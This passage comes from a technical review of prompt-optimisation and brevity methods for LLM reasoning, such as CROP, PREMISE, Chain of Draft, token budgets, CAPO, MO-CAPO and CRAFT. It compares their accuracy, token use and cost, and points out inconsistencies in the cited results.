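Yu and colleagues compared this prompt with an ordinary one of about 70 to 80 tokens. The next table shows how it changed accuracy, hidden reasoning and total output (reasoning plus the visible response).

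| Target model and task | Accuracy | Hidden reasoning | Total output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, GSM8K | 94% → 95% | −79% | −79% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, SVAMP | 96% → 97% | −62% | −65% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, MATH-500 | 97% → 96% | −22% | −28% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, GSM8K | 96% → 95% | −56% | −65% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, SVAMP | 95% → 96% | −38% | −49% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, MATH-500 | 95% → 96% | −31% | −42% |
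| o1, GSM8K | 96% → 97% | +306% | +188% |
| o1, SVAMP | 97% → 96% | +100% | +55% |
| o1, MATH-500 | 98% → 97% | +42% | +17% |

With PREMISE, Claude and Gemini produced shorter output on all three benchmarks. The reduction was smallest on MATH-500, the hardest of the three, as one would expect if harder problems require more of the reasoning. PREMISE did not shorten o1's output on any of the benchmarks.

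The abstract claims that PREMISE reduced reasoning tokens by up to 87.5%, but the largest reduction in the main results is 79%. Yu and colleagues also state that total output fell by at least 75% with Claude and Gemini on GSM8K and SVAMP, but only one of the four combinations of model and dataset reached that figure.

Some of the costs also conflict. The text reports an 82% saving for Claude on SVAMP, but the figures in the results table work out to 63%. For o1 on SVAMP, the table shows the cost per question falling from $0.026 to $0.015 even though both input and output increased. At the prices implied by o1's GSM8K results, the new cost would be about $0.049, nearly twice the original.

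The most serious conflict concerns Gemini's accuracy on MATH-500 with PREMISE. In their discussion, Yu and colleagues give it as 82%, a drop of 14 points, and explain that Gemini skipped steps that long proofs need. Their table gives 96%, one point better than the ordinary prompt. This would be an important case of excessive brevity harming a capable model, but only if the discussion is right, because the table shows no drop in accuracy.

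Every other accuracy difference in the table is one point. Yu and colleagues don't state how many questions they used, but their percentages are all whole numbers. If they used 100 questions, one point would be one answer, and the 95% margin of error for the difference between two independent scores of 95% would be about six points. The results would then be compatible with either no loss of accuracy or a loss larger than CROP's.

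PREMISE gave different results in a system where several model calls plan, solve and review a problem. There it reduced o1's hidden reasoning on all three benchmarks and cut its cost by 10% to 29%. But with Claude on SVAMP, hidden reasoning rose by 20%, cost rose by 15% and accuracy fell from 91% to 89%. The same prompt can therefore lengthen a model's reasoning in one system and shorten it in another. One possible reason is that shorter messages leave the other calls less to read and discuss.

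### What caused the savings?

CROP adds a brevity critique to TextGrad and includes length in the score used to select prompts. Shah and colleagues always used both, so the critique may have produced shorter drafts, or the score may have selected short drafts that would have appeared anyway. The second explanation is plausible because TextGrad's prompts already contained requests to be concise. Running TextGrad with CROP's score, and CROP with selection by accuracy alone, would separate the two effects.

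PREMISE has a more useful comparison. Yu and colleagues tested the joint version against one that considered only accuracy and one that considered only length. The accuracy-only version used more tokens than the joint one, while the length-only version used the fewest and lost about four points of accuracy. This suggests that the optimiser's objective influences response length and that accuracy feedback helps limit the loss of accuracy, at least for the unnamed model and benchmark they used.

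Another of their comparisons roughly separates the effect of a prompt's length from that of its content. Sketch-of-Thought, a fixed method for getting models to reason in abbreviated notes, used prompts about as long as PREMISE's. On GSM8K, Claude received 624 tokens of input and wrote 487 tokens of hidden reasoning with Sketch-of-Thought, while with PREMISE it received 650 and wrote 218. Gemini received 603 and wrote 1,013 with Sketch-of-Thought, and received 598 and wrote 410 with PREMISE. The content of the instructions must account for most of these differences in reasoning length.

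The evaluations of the two methods also measured different kinds of reasoning. CROP's target models, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Qwen2.5 7B, write all of their reasoning in the visible response, where the brevity evaluator can read and criticise it. A model with hidden reasoning could shorten its visible response while thinking for longer, as o1 did with PREMISE. CROP's large savings may not carry over to such models unless the program also counts hidden tokens.

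Neither method shows how much of the saving requires optimisation. Adding "Be concise." to the chain-of-thought prompt alone cut Gemini's average GSM8K response from 198.4 tokens to 120.8, so CROP added less than the comparison with plain chain of thought suggests.

Later work has moved away from simply criticising long responses. *TextReg* (2026), for example, limits the growth of the prompt. In one of its experiments, TextGrad's prompt grew from 41 tokens to 351, and accuracy on unfamiliar tasks ended below its starting level. With TextReg, prompts reached 135 to 160 tokens and accuracy ended five points above the starting level. REVOLVE, an existing optimiser, produced similarly short prompts but did consistently worse on unfamiliar tasks, so short prompts alone didn't explain TextReg's gain.

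Wu, Chen and colleagues (2026) found in *Think Earlier, Not Longer* that an ambiguous prompt can make a model spend its first steps exploring what the task might mean, which uses tokens without improving accuracy. Their method trains a small model to add brief clarifications to the prompt. These made the prompt slightly longer but shortened the reasoning, improving reasoning efficiency by up to 52% without reducing accuracy.

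## Fixed instructions to be brief

A person can ask for brevity without an optimiser by adding one line to the prompt. CROP needs hundreds of model calls per round, so it is worth running only if its prompts do better than that line. Shah and colleagues tested three handwritten instructions, each placed after "Think step by step": to be concise, to use only numbers or equations, and to abbreviate words as much as possible. The table gives average response length in tokens, with accuracy in brackets.

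| Target model and task | CROP | Be concise | Only numbers | Abbreviate | Break-even λ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.0 Flash, GSM8K | 50.0 (93.4%) | 120.8 (96.2%) | 113.0 (91.4%) | 145.7 (95.1%) | 0.08 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash, Object Counting | 19.6 (94.8%) | 59.0 (96.0%) | 55.0 (92.5%) | 92.0 (95.0%) | 0.03 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash, LogiQA | 181.0 (64.2%) | 301.0 (65.1%) | 423.0 (61.9%) | 422.0 (65.3%) | 0.04 |
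| Qwen2.5 7B, GSM8K | 21.3 (87.8%) | 82.3 (90.4%) | 31.1 (85.1%) | 72.4 (88.2%) | 0.05 |
| Qwen2.5 7B, Object Counting | 12.1 (90.1%) | 46.6 (92.7%) | 16.2 (81.5%) | 39.7 (90.2%) | 0.04 |
| Qwen2.5 7B, LogiQA | 84.2 (59.3%) | 152.3 (61.1%) | 32.8 (50.8%) | 212.0 (54.7%) | 0.08 |

In all six cases, "Be concise" was more accurate than CROP but produced longer responses. Compared with plain chain of thought, it cut response length by 17% to 47% and changed accuracy by less than a point.

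The better choice depends on λ, which sets how heavily CROP's score penalises length. For Gemini on GSM8K, the scores are:

- "Be concise": 0.962 − λ × (120.8 ÷ 198.4)
- CROP: 0.934 − λ × (50.0 ÷ 198.4)

The two scores are equal when λ = 0.028 ÷ 0.357, or about 0.08. Below that value the handwritten instruction scores higher, while at Shah and colleagues' setting of 0.2 CROP scores higher, at 0.884 to 0.840. The last column of the table gives the break-even λ for the other cases, and it is never above 0.08.

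With Gemini on GSM8K, CROP saved about 2,500 tokens for each extra wrong answer compared with "be concise". At $10 per million tokens, that is 2.5 cents. Compared with plain chain of thought, CROP saved about three times as many tokens per extra wrong answer.

CROP has a clearer advantage over the other two instructions. It was shorter and more accurate than "only numbers" in five of the six cases. The exception was Qwen on LogiQA, where "only numbers" was shorter than CROP but less accurate than giving no reasoning (50.8% against 54.0%), presumably because logic arguments contain few numbers. Abbreviation saved less than one might expect, perhaps because a tokenizer often stores a common word as one token and splits an unusual abbreviation into several.

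A developer could also match CROP's average response length by randomly sending some questions with "be concise" and the rest with an instruction not to reason. On GSM8K with Gemini, a mix that averaged 50 tokens would score about 68%, far below CROP's 93.4%. On LogiQA, a mix that averaged 181 tokens would score about 63.2%, only a point below CROP. At the same response length, optimising the prompt therefore improved accuracy a lot on the arithmetic task but very little on the logic task.

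### Thirty-one ways to ask

The three instructions come from a larger set that Lee, Che and Peng tested in *How Well do LLMs Compress Their Own Chain-of-Thought?* (2025). They gave five models 31 different prompts on three maths benchmarks, with 500 problems from each. Some prompts limited the number of words, letters, tokens or steps. Others asked for bullet points, no spaces, bad grammar or Chinese. These are some of the results on maths questions from MMLU-Pro, a harder version of the multiple-choice test MMLU:

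| Instruction | GPT-4o | GPT-4o mini |
|---|---|---|
| Think step by step | 585 (80.8%) | 506 (75.0%) |
| Be concise | 415 (80.4%) | 418 (74.8%) |
| Abbreviate words | 275 (74.2%) | 259 (56.6%) |
| Only numbers or equations | 221 (79.4%) | 189 (68.8%) |
| No proper grammar | 189 (78.8%) | 119 (61.0%) |
| Only bullet points | 185 (75.0%) | 128 (63.0%) |
| Only the final answer | 9 (41.8%) | 6 (32.4%) |

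When Lee and colleagues plotted accuracy against reasoning length, most prompts fell close to a single curve. They concluded that the length of the reasoning matters far more than its form. If so, a brevity critique could only choose a point on the curve, which a person could also do by trying a few handwritten instructions.

The curve is only approximate, however. GPT-4o mini wrote 70 more tokens when abbreviating than when using only numbers, yet scored 12 points lower. Lee and colleagues acknowledge that weaker models depart from the curve more often on harder problems. Gemini also departed from it on GSM8K, where it wrote less than half as much with CROP's prompt as with "only numbers" and was more accurate. Content can matter at a given length, so an optimiser has some room to improve on a poor instruction.

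### The minimum number of tokens a problem needs

Lee and colleagues explain the curve with what they call token complexity. They define it, for a given model and problem, as the response length in tokens at or above which the model answers correctly and below which it answers incorrectly. On one problem from the MATH-500 benchmark, Claude 3.5 Sonnet's threshold was about 53 tokens, and 29 of the 31 prompts fitted the rule.

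For each problem, the researchers estimated τ as the threshold that best separated right answers from wrong ones. These thresholds correctly classified 90% to 97% of responses, depending on the model and benchmark. This is weaker evidence for the rule than it would be if the researchers had not fitted and tested each threshold on the same 31 responses. Also, if the model solves a problem with every prompt, or with none, a threshold can classify all the responses correctly whether or not length matters.

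A fixed instruction wastes tokens because some problems need fewer than others. Suppose three problems need 10, 50 and 240 tokens. A model instructed to write 240 tokens every time solves all three but uses 720 tokens, while writing only what each problem needs would use 300. With a total limit of 60 tokens, the model would do best to solve the first two and skip the third.

By this reasoning, the fewest tokens a model can use per problem without losing accuracy is the average of its thresholds. For Claude 3.5 Sonnet on GSM8K, that is 18 tokens, compared with 200 for ordinary chain of thought and 136 with the instruction "be concise". Across all the models and benchmarks, "be concise" shortened responses by a factor of 1.2 to 1.5, but the theoretical limit was a factor of 2.6 to 11. The minimum also depends on the model. Claude 3.5 Haiku was nearly as accurate as Sonnet on GSM8K but needed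 42 tokens on average.

No practical prompt is likely to reach this limit. The model would need each threshold in advance, and the formula assigns no tokens to problems that no prompt solves. Models adapt to some extent without being told to, writing more on harder problems under every prompt that Lee and colleagues tried. The researchers came closest to the limit by asking first for the answer alone, then for full reasoning only if the answer was wrong, but this requires a perfect checker.

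### Chain of Draft

*Chain of Draft* (Xu, Xie and colleagues, 2025) uses a handwritten prompt to aim for responses as short as CROP's. It asks models to think step by step but keep only a "minimum draft" of each step, with at most five words. For a problem about lollipops, the whole response might be "20 − x = 12; x = 20 − 12 = 8". The prompt also includes worked examples with short drafts written by hand.

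On GSM8K, Chain of Draft cut GPT-4o's average response from 205 tokens to 44 and lowered its accuracy from 95.4% to 91.1%. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's average response fell from 190 tokens to 40, and its accuracy fell from 95.8% to 91.4%. On a task about whether statements about sports are plausible, Claude's responses shrank from 189 tokens to 14 while its accuracy rose from 93.2% to 97.3%. The abstract's claim that Chain of Draft needs as little as 7.6% of the tokens comes from that task.

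Accuracy depended on the worked examples. Without them, GPT-4o scored 84.4% on GSM8K with 76 tokens, and Claude scored only 65.5% with 74, barely better than the 61.9% it reached by answering directly. Xu and colleagues suspect that training data contained few such terse drafts. Small models lost a lot of accuracy even in the main small-model test, where Qwen2.5 3B fell from 59.1% to 43.1%.

Shah and colleagues say the responses that CROP's prompts produce resemble Chain of Draft, but they did not test Chain of Draft itself. It would have been the most useful baseline, because its responses are about the same length. CROP's printed prompts contain no worked examples, and Gemini 2.0 Flash still reached 93.4% on GSM8K. The optimiser may have found better wording than Chain of Draft's five-word rule, or Gemini 2.0 Flash may only be better at terse reasoning than the models Xu and colleagues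 used.

### Token budgets and how models exceed them

A more direct approach is to set a token limit. In *Token-Budget-Aware LLM Reasoning*, Han, Wang and colleagues (2024) added one to the usual request to think step by step. On one word problem, GPT-4o mini wrote 258 tokens without a limit, 86 when told to use fewer than 50, and 157 when told to use fewer than 10. The researchers call this effect token elasticity. When a budget is too small to meet, the model largely disregards it and writes more than it would under a looser one.

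The TALE-EP method has the model estimate how many tokens a question needs and then answer within that estimate. Across six sets of maths problems, GPT-4o mini's average output fell from 461 tokens to 149, and its accuracy fell from 83.8% to 81.0%. Accuracy fell much more on college-level maths, from 78% to 70%.

Estimating a budget may not be worth the extra call. Lee and colleagues found that with GPT-4o, TALE-EP used more tokens than the instruction to ignore grammar and was slightly less accurate. The lengths it produced also correlated no better with the problems' thresholds (its rank correlation was 0.51, against 0.54 for the grammar instruction).

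Shah and colleagues left word and token limits out of their main comparison, partly because their model often exceeded them. Limits can also cause problems when a model obeys them. *Reasoning about Reasoning* (2026) reports an experiment in which GPT-5.2, with its hidden reasoning switched off, had to reason in exactly 50, 100 or 200 words. Accuracy fell as the inputs grew longer, because tasks such as finding a path through a network need more steps when the network is larger. A limit that works on short training questions may therefore fail on longer ones when the prompt is used.

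A program can also enforce a token budget from outside the model. *THOUGHTTERMINATOR* (Pu, Saxon and colleagues, 2025) interrupted reasoning models at least every 250 tokens to tell them how many tokens remained, and forced an answer when the budget ran out. This removed most of the excess reasoning in all five models tested. Accuracy rose from 50% to 80% for the smallest model, which had been rambling, but fell from 94% to 80% for QwQ-32B, which had been using its tokens well.

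### Effort settings and hidden reasoning

On 2026 models, developers mainly control reasoning length by choosing an effort level outside the prompt, and the model adjusts how much it reasons on each question. According to OpenAI's *Using GPT-6*, GPT-6.1 Sol has five levels from low to max, and neither it nor GPT-6 Astra can run with reasoning switched off. Google Cloud lists similar levels for Gemini 3 models, and Vercel, which resells access to those models, advises developers to use the levels instead of the older numerical budgets.

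Anthropic's *Effort* describes an effort level as "a behavioral signal, not a strict token budget". The only firm limit is a cap on total output, which cuts a response off without making the reasoning more concise. OpenAI's *Reasoning models* warns that a response can hit the cap before any visible text appears, and the customer still pays for the hidden reasoning.

On Claude Fable 5.2, the effort level barely changes the length of the visible reply, so Anthropic recommends controlling that length through the prompt. To reduce hidden reasoning, Anthropic's *Steering thinking* suggests a system prompt that tells Claude to reserve extended thinking for problems that need it. It also reports that adding "Answer directly without deliberating" to a message did not stop Fable 5.2 from thinking at medium effort or above, and recommends lowering the effort level first.

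Experiments with other models show equally mixed results:

- Han and colleagues' token budgets cut o3-mini's output on college maths from 1,164 tokens to 678, with accuracy almost unchanged. This count evidently includes hidden reasoning, since o3-mini used 602 tokens even when told to answer directly, while GPT-4o used five.
- The concise-reasoning prompt in *SEER* shortened Qwen3-8B's reasoning by 31% on both sets of problems but QwQ-32B's by only 5% and 8%. Qwen3-8B also became 3 to 4 points more accurate, possibly because fewer responses ran out of tokens before finishing.
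- *ReasonIF* (2025) found that many reasoning models appear to follow instructions in their answers but often break them in their reasoning, including limits on the number of words.

A lower effort level is therefore the obvious alternative to an optimised prompt on current models. CROP's experiments cannot show which is better, because neither of its target models has hidden reasoning to adjust. Finding the right level also takes testing. *To Think or Not To Think, That is The Question* (2026) reports that changing the effort level of GPT models made almost no difference to accuracy on questions about what other people believe. In its tests of open models with capped reasoning, the best cap for Qwen-32B was 2,000 tokens on one such benchmark and 1,000 on another.

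## Searches that put a price on tokens

Besides asking for shorter text through a critique or a fixed instruction, a search can measure length and either subtract it from a prompt's score or weigh it against accuracy when deciding which prompts to keep. CROP does this with response length, but most other methods count only the tokens in the prompt, so they can prefer a short prompt that makes the target model write a long response.

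### CAPO's penalty on prompt length

CAPO (Cost-Aware Prompt Optimization) is an evolutionary method. It keeps a population of ten prompts, each with an instruction and up to five worked examples, and repeats three steps:

1. A language model merges the instructions of two randomly chosen prompts, and the new prompt takes its worked examples from both. This happens four times per round.
2. The model rephrases each new instruction. The program then adds a worked example, removes one or leaves the number unchanged.
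3. The ten old prompts and the four new ones compete, and ten survive.

The competition uses racing, a technique that stops testing weak candidates early. Zehle and colleagues split 300 examples into ten blocks of 30. After each block, the program compares the prompts' scores on the same examples and drops any prompt that at least ten others significantly outperform. Testing stops once ten prompts remain or all the blocks have been used.

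Racing saved 44% of the evaluations on average. On AG News, a task of sorting news stories into four categories, the same budget allowed more than 70 rounds with racing and about 19 without it. But the extra rounds did not lead to better final prompts. On AG News and GSM8K, accuracy was slightly higher without racing, though the differences were within the variation between runs.

The score in the race includes a penalty for length:

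S = accuracy − 0.05 × (prompt tokens ÷ tokens in the longest starting prompt)

The length penalty subtracts five percentage points from the accuracy score of a prompt as long as the longest starting prompt. If that starting prompt had 1,000 tokens, the penalty would be one point per 200 tokens, so cutting 50 tokens from an instruction would raise its score by a quarter of a point. One correct answer in a block of 30 adds 3.3 points, so the penalty will seldom decide between two instructions early in a race. It has more influence on the number of worked examples, which can add hundreds of tokens. The penalty per token also varies between runs, because the program gives each starting prompt a random number of examples.

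CAPO had the highest accuracy in 11 of 15 combinations of model and task. Its largest lead was on GSM8K with Llama 3.3 70B, where it reached 73.7% and the next best method reached 51.9%. Without worked examples, CAPO reached 59.2%, so the examples added 14.5 points, far more than the penalty was likely to subtract.

That may be why the penalty did not reliably shorten the final prompts. Zehle and colleagues repeated the two tasks without the penalty. The columns of prompt lengths in their table appear to be swapped, since they contradict another table in the paper. If the columns are swapped back, the best GSM8K prompt averaged 481 words with the penalty and 297 without it, while the best AG News prompt averaged 110 words with it and 128 without. The penalty did reduce the average prompt length across the whole population as the search went on, and larger penalties reduced it more.

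CAPO's penalty does not count response length, which Zehle and colleagues identify as a major cost for future work to address. This could matter especially for CAPO because many of its worked examples contain a full chain of thought, which the target model may imitate.

### Separate prices for input and output

Büssing, Schlager and colleagues (2026), in *MO-CAPO*, a successor to CAPO from an overlapping team, count both sides of the bill. The cost of answering question x with prompt p is:

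c(p, x) = w_in × input tokens + w_out × output tokens

The program averages this over the test questions. The weights are prices per million tokens, so the result is the cost in dollars of a million calls. The researchers took average prices from OpenRouter, a service that sells access to models from many providers. Output cost about four times as much as input for the three open models they tested, eight times as much for GPT-5.2 Pro and nine times as much for Claude Opus 4.6. The formula also covers hidden reasoning if the program counts it as output, as providers do when billing.

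Two prompts that MO-CAPO found for Qwen3 30B show how much the second term can matter. The task was MBPP, a set of short Python programming problems, and the score is the share of tests that the model's code passes. The token counts below are the costs divided by the prices of $0.11 for input and $0.41 for output.

| | Shorter prompt | Longer prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Input tokens per call | about 141 | about 218 |
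| Output tokens per call | about 91 | about 55 |
| Input cost per million calls | $15.52 | $23.99 |
| Output cost per million calls | $37.13 | $22.64 |
| Total cost per million calls | $52.65 | $46.63 |
| Tests passed | 35.3% | 37.9% |

The longer prompt costs 55% more than the shorter one when only input is counted, but 11% less when output is included, and it also gets better results. This is probably because it includes instructions to write a compact function and leave out any commentary, while the shorter prompt only describes the task and the answer format. The longer prompt uses 77 more input tokens and 35 fewer output tokens, so it is cheaper whenever an output token costs more than about 2.2 times as much as an input token. This was true of every model whose prices the researchers list.

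CAPO's penalty would have favoured the shorter prompt. So would Promptomatix, a 2025 framework that, according to Büssing and colleagues, also combines performance and prompt length with a fixed weight.

However, pricing output made little difference to the search. Büssing and colleagues set each price to zero in turn and compared token use with that of the full method. They used Qwen3 30B on GSM8K and on Subj, a task of labelling sentences as subjective or objective.

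| Price removed | Input, GSM8K | Output, GSM8K | Input, Subj | Output, Subj |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input | +125% | −6% | +225% | 0% |
| Output | +6% | +1% | +5% | +41% |
| Both | +113% | −5% | +243% | +10% |

Without a price on output, responses were only 1% longer on GSM8K. They were 41% longer on Subj, but this increase varied so much between the three runs that it could be due to chance. Büssing and colleagues explain that the optimiser controls the prompt directly but the response only indirectly. MO-CAPO drafts prompts by asking a model to merge and rephrase existing ones, without mentioning response length. A price on output can therefore only favour drafts that happen to produce short responses.

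MO-CAPO penalises long responses but doesn't write critiques of them, and on GSM8K the penalty had almost no effect. CROP's large savings therefore probably came more from its brevity critiques than from its penalty for long responses, although CROP and MO-CAPO differ in many other ways.

The table also shows that longer prompts don't always lead to longer answers. When the search on GSM8K ignored both prices, input more than doubled, but responses became 5% shorter. Much of the added input may have been worked examples, which can show a model how briefly to answer.

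### Choosing the trade-off before or after the search

CAPO combines accuracy and length in a single score, so someone has to decide before the search how many tokens a point of accuracy is worth. MO-CAPO instead looks for a Pareto front of accuracy and cost, which gives the user a list of prompts to choose from afterwards. Büssing and colleagues print three prompts from one such list, for Mistral Small 3.2 24B on Subj.

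| Prompt | Accuracy | Cost per million calls |
|---|---|---|
| Brief instruction, no examples | 64.0% | $9.35 |
| Brief instruction, one example | 76.2% | $14.35 |
| Detailed instruction, three examples | 89.0% | $26.62 |

Now suppose a search used a weighted sum:

S = accuracy in points − w × cost in dollars per million calls

The middle prompt scores 12.2 points more than the cheapest and costs $5.00 more, a gain of 2.44 points per dollar. The most accurate prompt scores another 12.8 points and costs another $12.27, a gain of 1.04 points per dollar. The sum is therefore highest for the most accurate prompt when w is below 1.04, for the middle prompt when w is between 1.04 and 2.44, and for the cheapest prompt when w is above 2.44. The search normally returns one prompt for each value of w, so a user who regrets their choice of w has to run it again.

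Per million calls, the most accurate prompt gives 250,000 more correct answers than the cheapest and costs $17.27 more, or about 0.007 cents for each extra correct answer. Very few applications would justify using the cheapest prompt. That is easy to see when all three prompts can be compared, but someone who had to set w before knowing what each level of accuracy would cost could easily have ended up with the cheapest one.

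A weighted sum can also miss a prompt that belongs on the front, whatever weight is used. Suppose the middle prompt had scored 70% instead of 76.2%. It would still belong on the front, because neither of the others is both cheaper and more accurate, and it would be the right choice for someone with a budget of $15 per million calls. But it would beat the cheapest prompt in the weighted sum only if w were below 1.2, and the most accurate one only if w were above 1.55, so no value of w would select it. On a graph of accuracy against cost, this happens to any prompt that lies below the straight line between two others.

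One weakness of a front is that its members are selected on a limited set of examples. Büssing and colleagues present both of the MBPP prompts above as members of a front, yet on the test questions the shorter one cost more and passed fewer tests than the longer one. For most combinations of model and task, though, they found that the quality of the front held up fairly well on new questions.

Câmara, Luz and colleagues (2025), in *MOPrompt*, searched for a Pareto front of accuracy and prompt length in a much simpler setting, labelling film reviews in Portuguese as positive or negative. They used NSGA-II, a standard algorithm that sorts candidate prompts into layers. The first layer is the Pareto front, the second contains the prompts that would form the front if the first layer were removed, and so on. The algorithm fills the next generation from the top layer down. When only part of a layer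 fits, the algorithm favours the prompts that differ most from their neighbours in accuracy and length.

The comparison was a version of EvoPrompt that selects by accuracy alone.

| Target model and setting | EvoPrompt | MOPrompt |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2B, no examples | 19 tokens (87%) | 12 tokens (85%) |
| Gemma 2B, with examples | 20 tokens (82%) | 13 tokens (81%) |
| Sabiazinho-3, no examples | 18 tokens (96%) | 11 tokens (96%) |
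| Sabiazinho-3, with examples | 16 tokens (97%) | 11 tokens (97%) |

Both methods gave the drafting model the same instructions, including a request for short prompts. The difference in length therefore probably comes from selection, and it shows that counting tokens against a prompt can work when the drafts vary in length. For Gemma without examples, EvoPrompt selected a prompt that asked the model to classify the opinion as positive or negative "by identifying whether the author shows approval or disapproval" (translated). MOPrompt selected one without the quoted phrase.

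The practical value of this saving is doubtful. Over a million calls, using seven fewer tokens per call saves $14 at $2 per million tokens, while a two-point difference in accuracy amounts to 20,000 correct answers. Câmara and colleagues also appear to have used the same 100 reviews for the search and for the final scores, so a two-point difference is two reviews. They counted tokens with a tool that splits text into words and punctuation marks, so the target models' tokenizers would give different counts. Like CAPO, MOPrompt counts only the tokens in the prompt.

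### Separate drafts for accuracy and for cost

Kumar, Khandelwal and colleagues (2026) argue in *CRAFT* that a search needs some drafts written for accuracy and others written for brevity, because pursuing accuracy alone inflates prompts and pursuing brevity alone removes useful instructions. CRAFT therefore uses two generators. The refiner, an existing optimiser called SCULPT, divides the prompt into a tree of sections, rules and examples, and edits the tree to correct errors. The condenser rewords, merges or deletes parts of the same tree to remove 10% to 20% of the tokens.

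CRAFT keeps four prompts. In each round, it writes up to eight refined and four condensed versions of each, up to 48 drafts in total, but tests only eight prompts. To choose them, it gives each candidate an optimistic score, its average so far plus an allowance for uncertainty, and picks those closest to the front that these scores would form. New drafts have no results yet and all get the same optimistic score, so the program favours the shorter ones and may never test some of the long ones.

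Kumar and colleagues tested each generator alone, and the results support using both. They call a prompt feasible if it scores at least 95% as well as the starting prompt. With the refiner alone, the shortest feasible prompt had 1,013 tokens on BeaverTails (labelling harmful content) and 2,130 on GoEmotions (labelling emotions), compared with 607 and 794 for the starting prompts. Selection rewarded short prompts throughout, but it could not shorten them when the drafts kept getting longer. With both generators, the shortest feasible prompts had 512 and 563 tokens. The condenser alone produced even shorter prompts, but its best scores were 10 points lower on BeaverTails and 5 points lower on GoEmotions. These figures come from single runs.

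The main comparison averaged two runs on six tasks, with GPT-5 as both optimiser and target model. One competitor used CRAFT's generators and testing budget but selected prompts by a weighted sum of accuracy and brevity. The table shows each method's best score, then the token length of its shortest feasible prompt, which may not be the prompt that achieved the best score.

| Task | Starting prompt | SCULPT, accuracy only | Weighted sum, equal weights | CRAFT |
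|---|---|---|---|---|
| BeaverTails | 54.0 / 607 | 61.0 / 1,607 | 57.5 / 296 | 62.0 / 613 |
| GoEmotions | 34.0 / 794 | 37.0 / 2,590 | 43.0 / 856 | 37.5 / 484 |
| Disambiguation QA | 76.6 / 512 | 82.3 / 1,240 | 76.0 / 251 | 77.7 / 225 |
| Causal Judgement | 68.5 / 499 | 76.9 / 1,784 | 63.1 / none | 74.2 / 351 |
| Formal Fallacies | 71.8 / 526 | 73.9 / 1,219 | 80.7 / 204 | 90.4 / 245 |
| Salient Translation | 62.1 / 419 | 71.7 / 1,290 | 61.8 / 98 | 68.4 / 190 |

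SCULPT's results are further evidence that optimising only for accuracy lengthens prompts. Even its shortest feasible prompts were 2.3 to 3.6 times as long as the starting prompts.

Kumar and colleagues conclude that weighted sums lead to "scalarization collapse", in which the prompts kept cover only a narrow region of the front. The results partly support this. With equal weights, the weighted sum often produced short prompts with modest scores, and on Causal Judgement it kept no feasible prompt. Changing the weights moved the prompts towards accuracy or brevity, as expected from the theory. CRAFT had the best average rank across measures of accuracy, cost and coverage of the front.

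Results on individual tasks are more mixed. By the same combined ranking, CRAFT and the equally weighted sum each came first on two of the six tasks. On GoEmotions, the equally weighted sum's best score was 5.5 points higher than CRAFT's. On BeaverTails, which Kumar and colleagues use to illustrate how CRAFT covers both ends of the front, CRAFT's shortest feasible prompt averaged six tokens more than the starting prompt. A weighted sum with 0.7 on accuracy reached nearly the same best score there (61.5 against CRAFT's 62.0), and its shortest feasible prompt had 419 tokens.

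CRAFT's fronts also have only two or three prompts each, and they are based on small tests. Four of the tasks have between 37 and 50 validation examples, and each round uses about an eighth of them, so each round tests a prompt on about five or six questions. Chance must have decided many of the comparisons between prompts, for the weighted sums as well as for CRAFT.

A more basic limitation is that CRAFT counts only prompt tokens, not response tokens. Its target model, GPT-5, writes hidden reasoning that could easily cost more than the prompt. On GoEmotions, CRAFT's shortest feasible prompt was 310 tokens shorter than the starting prompt. At $2 per million input tokens and $10 per million output tokens, a response only 62 tokens longer would cancel that saving. If the prompt were cached and billed at a twentieth of the input price, about three extra response tokens would cancel it.

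The shorter prompt could even cost more to send, because it might fall below the minimum length for caching. If that minimum were 512 tokens, a million calls at the same prices would cost about $79 with the 794-token starting prompt, once cached, and $968 with the 484-token replacement. None of these methods accounts for caching, although MO-CAPO could if its formula had a separate weight for cached input.

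### What the search costs

Nearly all the cost of a CAPO search comes from testing prompts. On average, 97% of the input tokens went to having the target model answer test questions, and only 3% to writing new prompts. Zehle and colleagues allowed each run five million input tokens. For EvoPrompt, which uses about as many, they estimated a total cost of about $34 with GPT-4.1 or $300 with Claude Opus 4 at 2025 prices, including up to three million output tokens. At $2 per million input tokens and $10 per million output tokens, the same search would cost $40.

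MO-CAPO stops testing weak prompts early, much as racing does. It tests a new prompt on 30 examples at a time, compares it with the most similar prompt on the current front, and stops if the existing prompt is better on both accuracy and cost. New prompts needed about 90 examples on average instead of 300. On GSM8K with GPT-OSS-120B, MO-CAPO examined 209 prompts, while a version without early stopping examined 46 on the same budget. MO-CAPO produced its first improved set of prompts after about 0.3 million tokens, compared with 2.5 million for the other version.

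MO-CAPO's wider search found a better front than the version without early stopping in 8 of 12 combinations of model and task. Searching for a whole front sacrificed little accuracy. The most accurate prompts on MO-CAPO's fronts ranked second on average, behind CAPO's and ahead of GEPA's, and the differences between these three methods were not statistically significant.

Writing new prompts takes up a larger share of the work when testing them requires fewer calls. Over eight rounds, CRAFT makes up to 384 calls to write new prompts. Testing them takes about 400 calls on a task with 50 validation examples and about 1,600 on a task with 200.

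Whether a search pays for itself depends on how often people use the prompt. Büssing and colleagues gave MO-CAPO a budget of 7.5 million tokens. At Qwen3 30B prices, that would cost $0.83 if every token were input and $3.08 if every token were output, not counting the calls that write new prompts. The longer MBPP prompt saves $6.02 per million calls compared with the shorter one, so it would recover the search cost after roughly 140,000 to 510,000 calls. A more expensive model with a similar ratio of input to output prices would need about as many calls, because the search cost and the savings would both scale with price. At 10,000 calls a month, a service would need between one and four years to recover the cost through token savings alone.

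## Updates that merge, prune or reject instructions

A search that penalises length can only select from the drafts it is given. Other methods leave length out of the main score and try to control how prompts are rewritten. Some tell the optimiser to merge or delete instructions, which should make prompts shorter. Others aim for stability by limiting how much the optimiser can change at once or by rejecting rewrites that make correct answers wrong. These restrictions protect useless rules as well as useful ones, so they may not shorten the prompt.

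Many of these methods borrow the word "regularisation" from numerical machine learning, where it means adding a penalty to the error that training minimises:

- L1: error + λ × Σ|w|
- L2: error + λ × Σw²

Here w is the model's weights and λ sets the strength of the penalty. L1 pushes unhelpful weights to exactly zero, while L2 shrinks large weights but rarely removes any.

### Asking the optimiser to simplify

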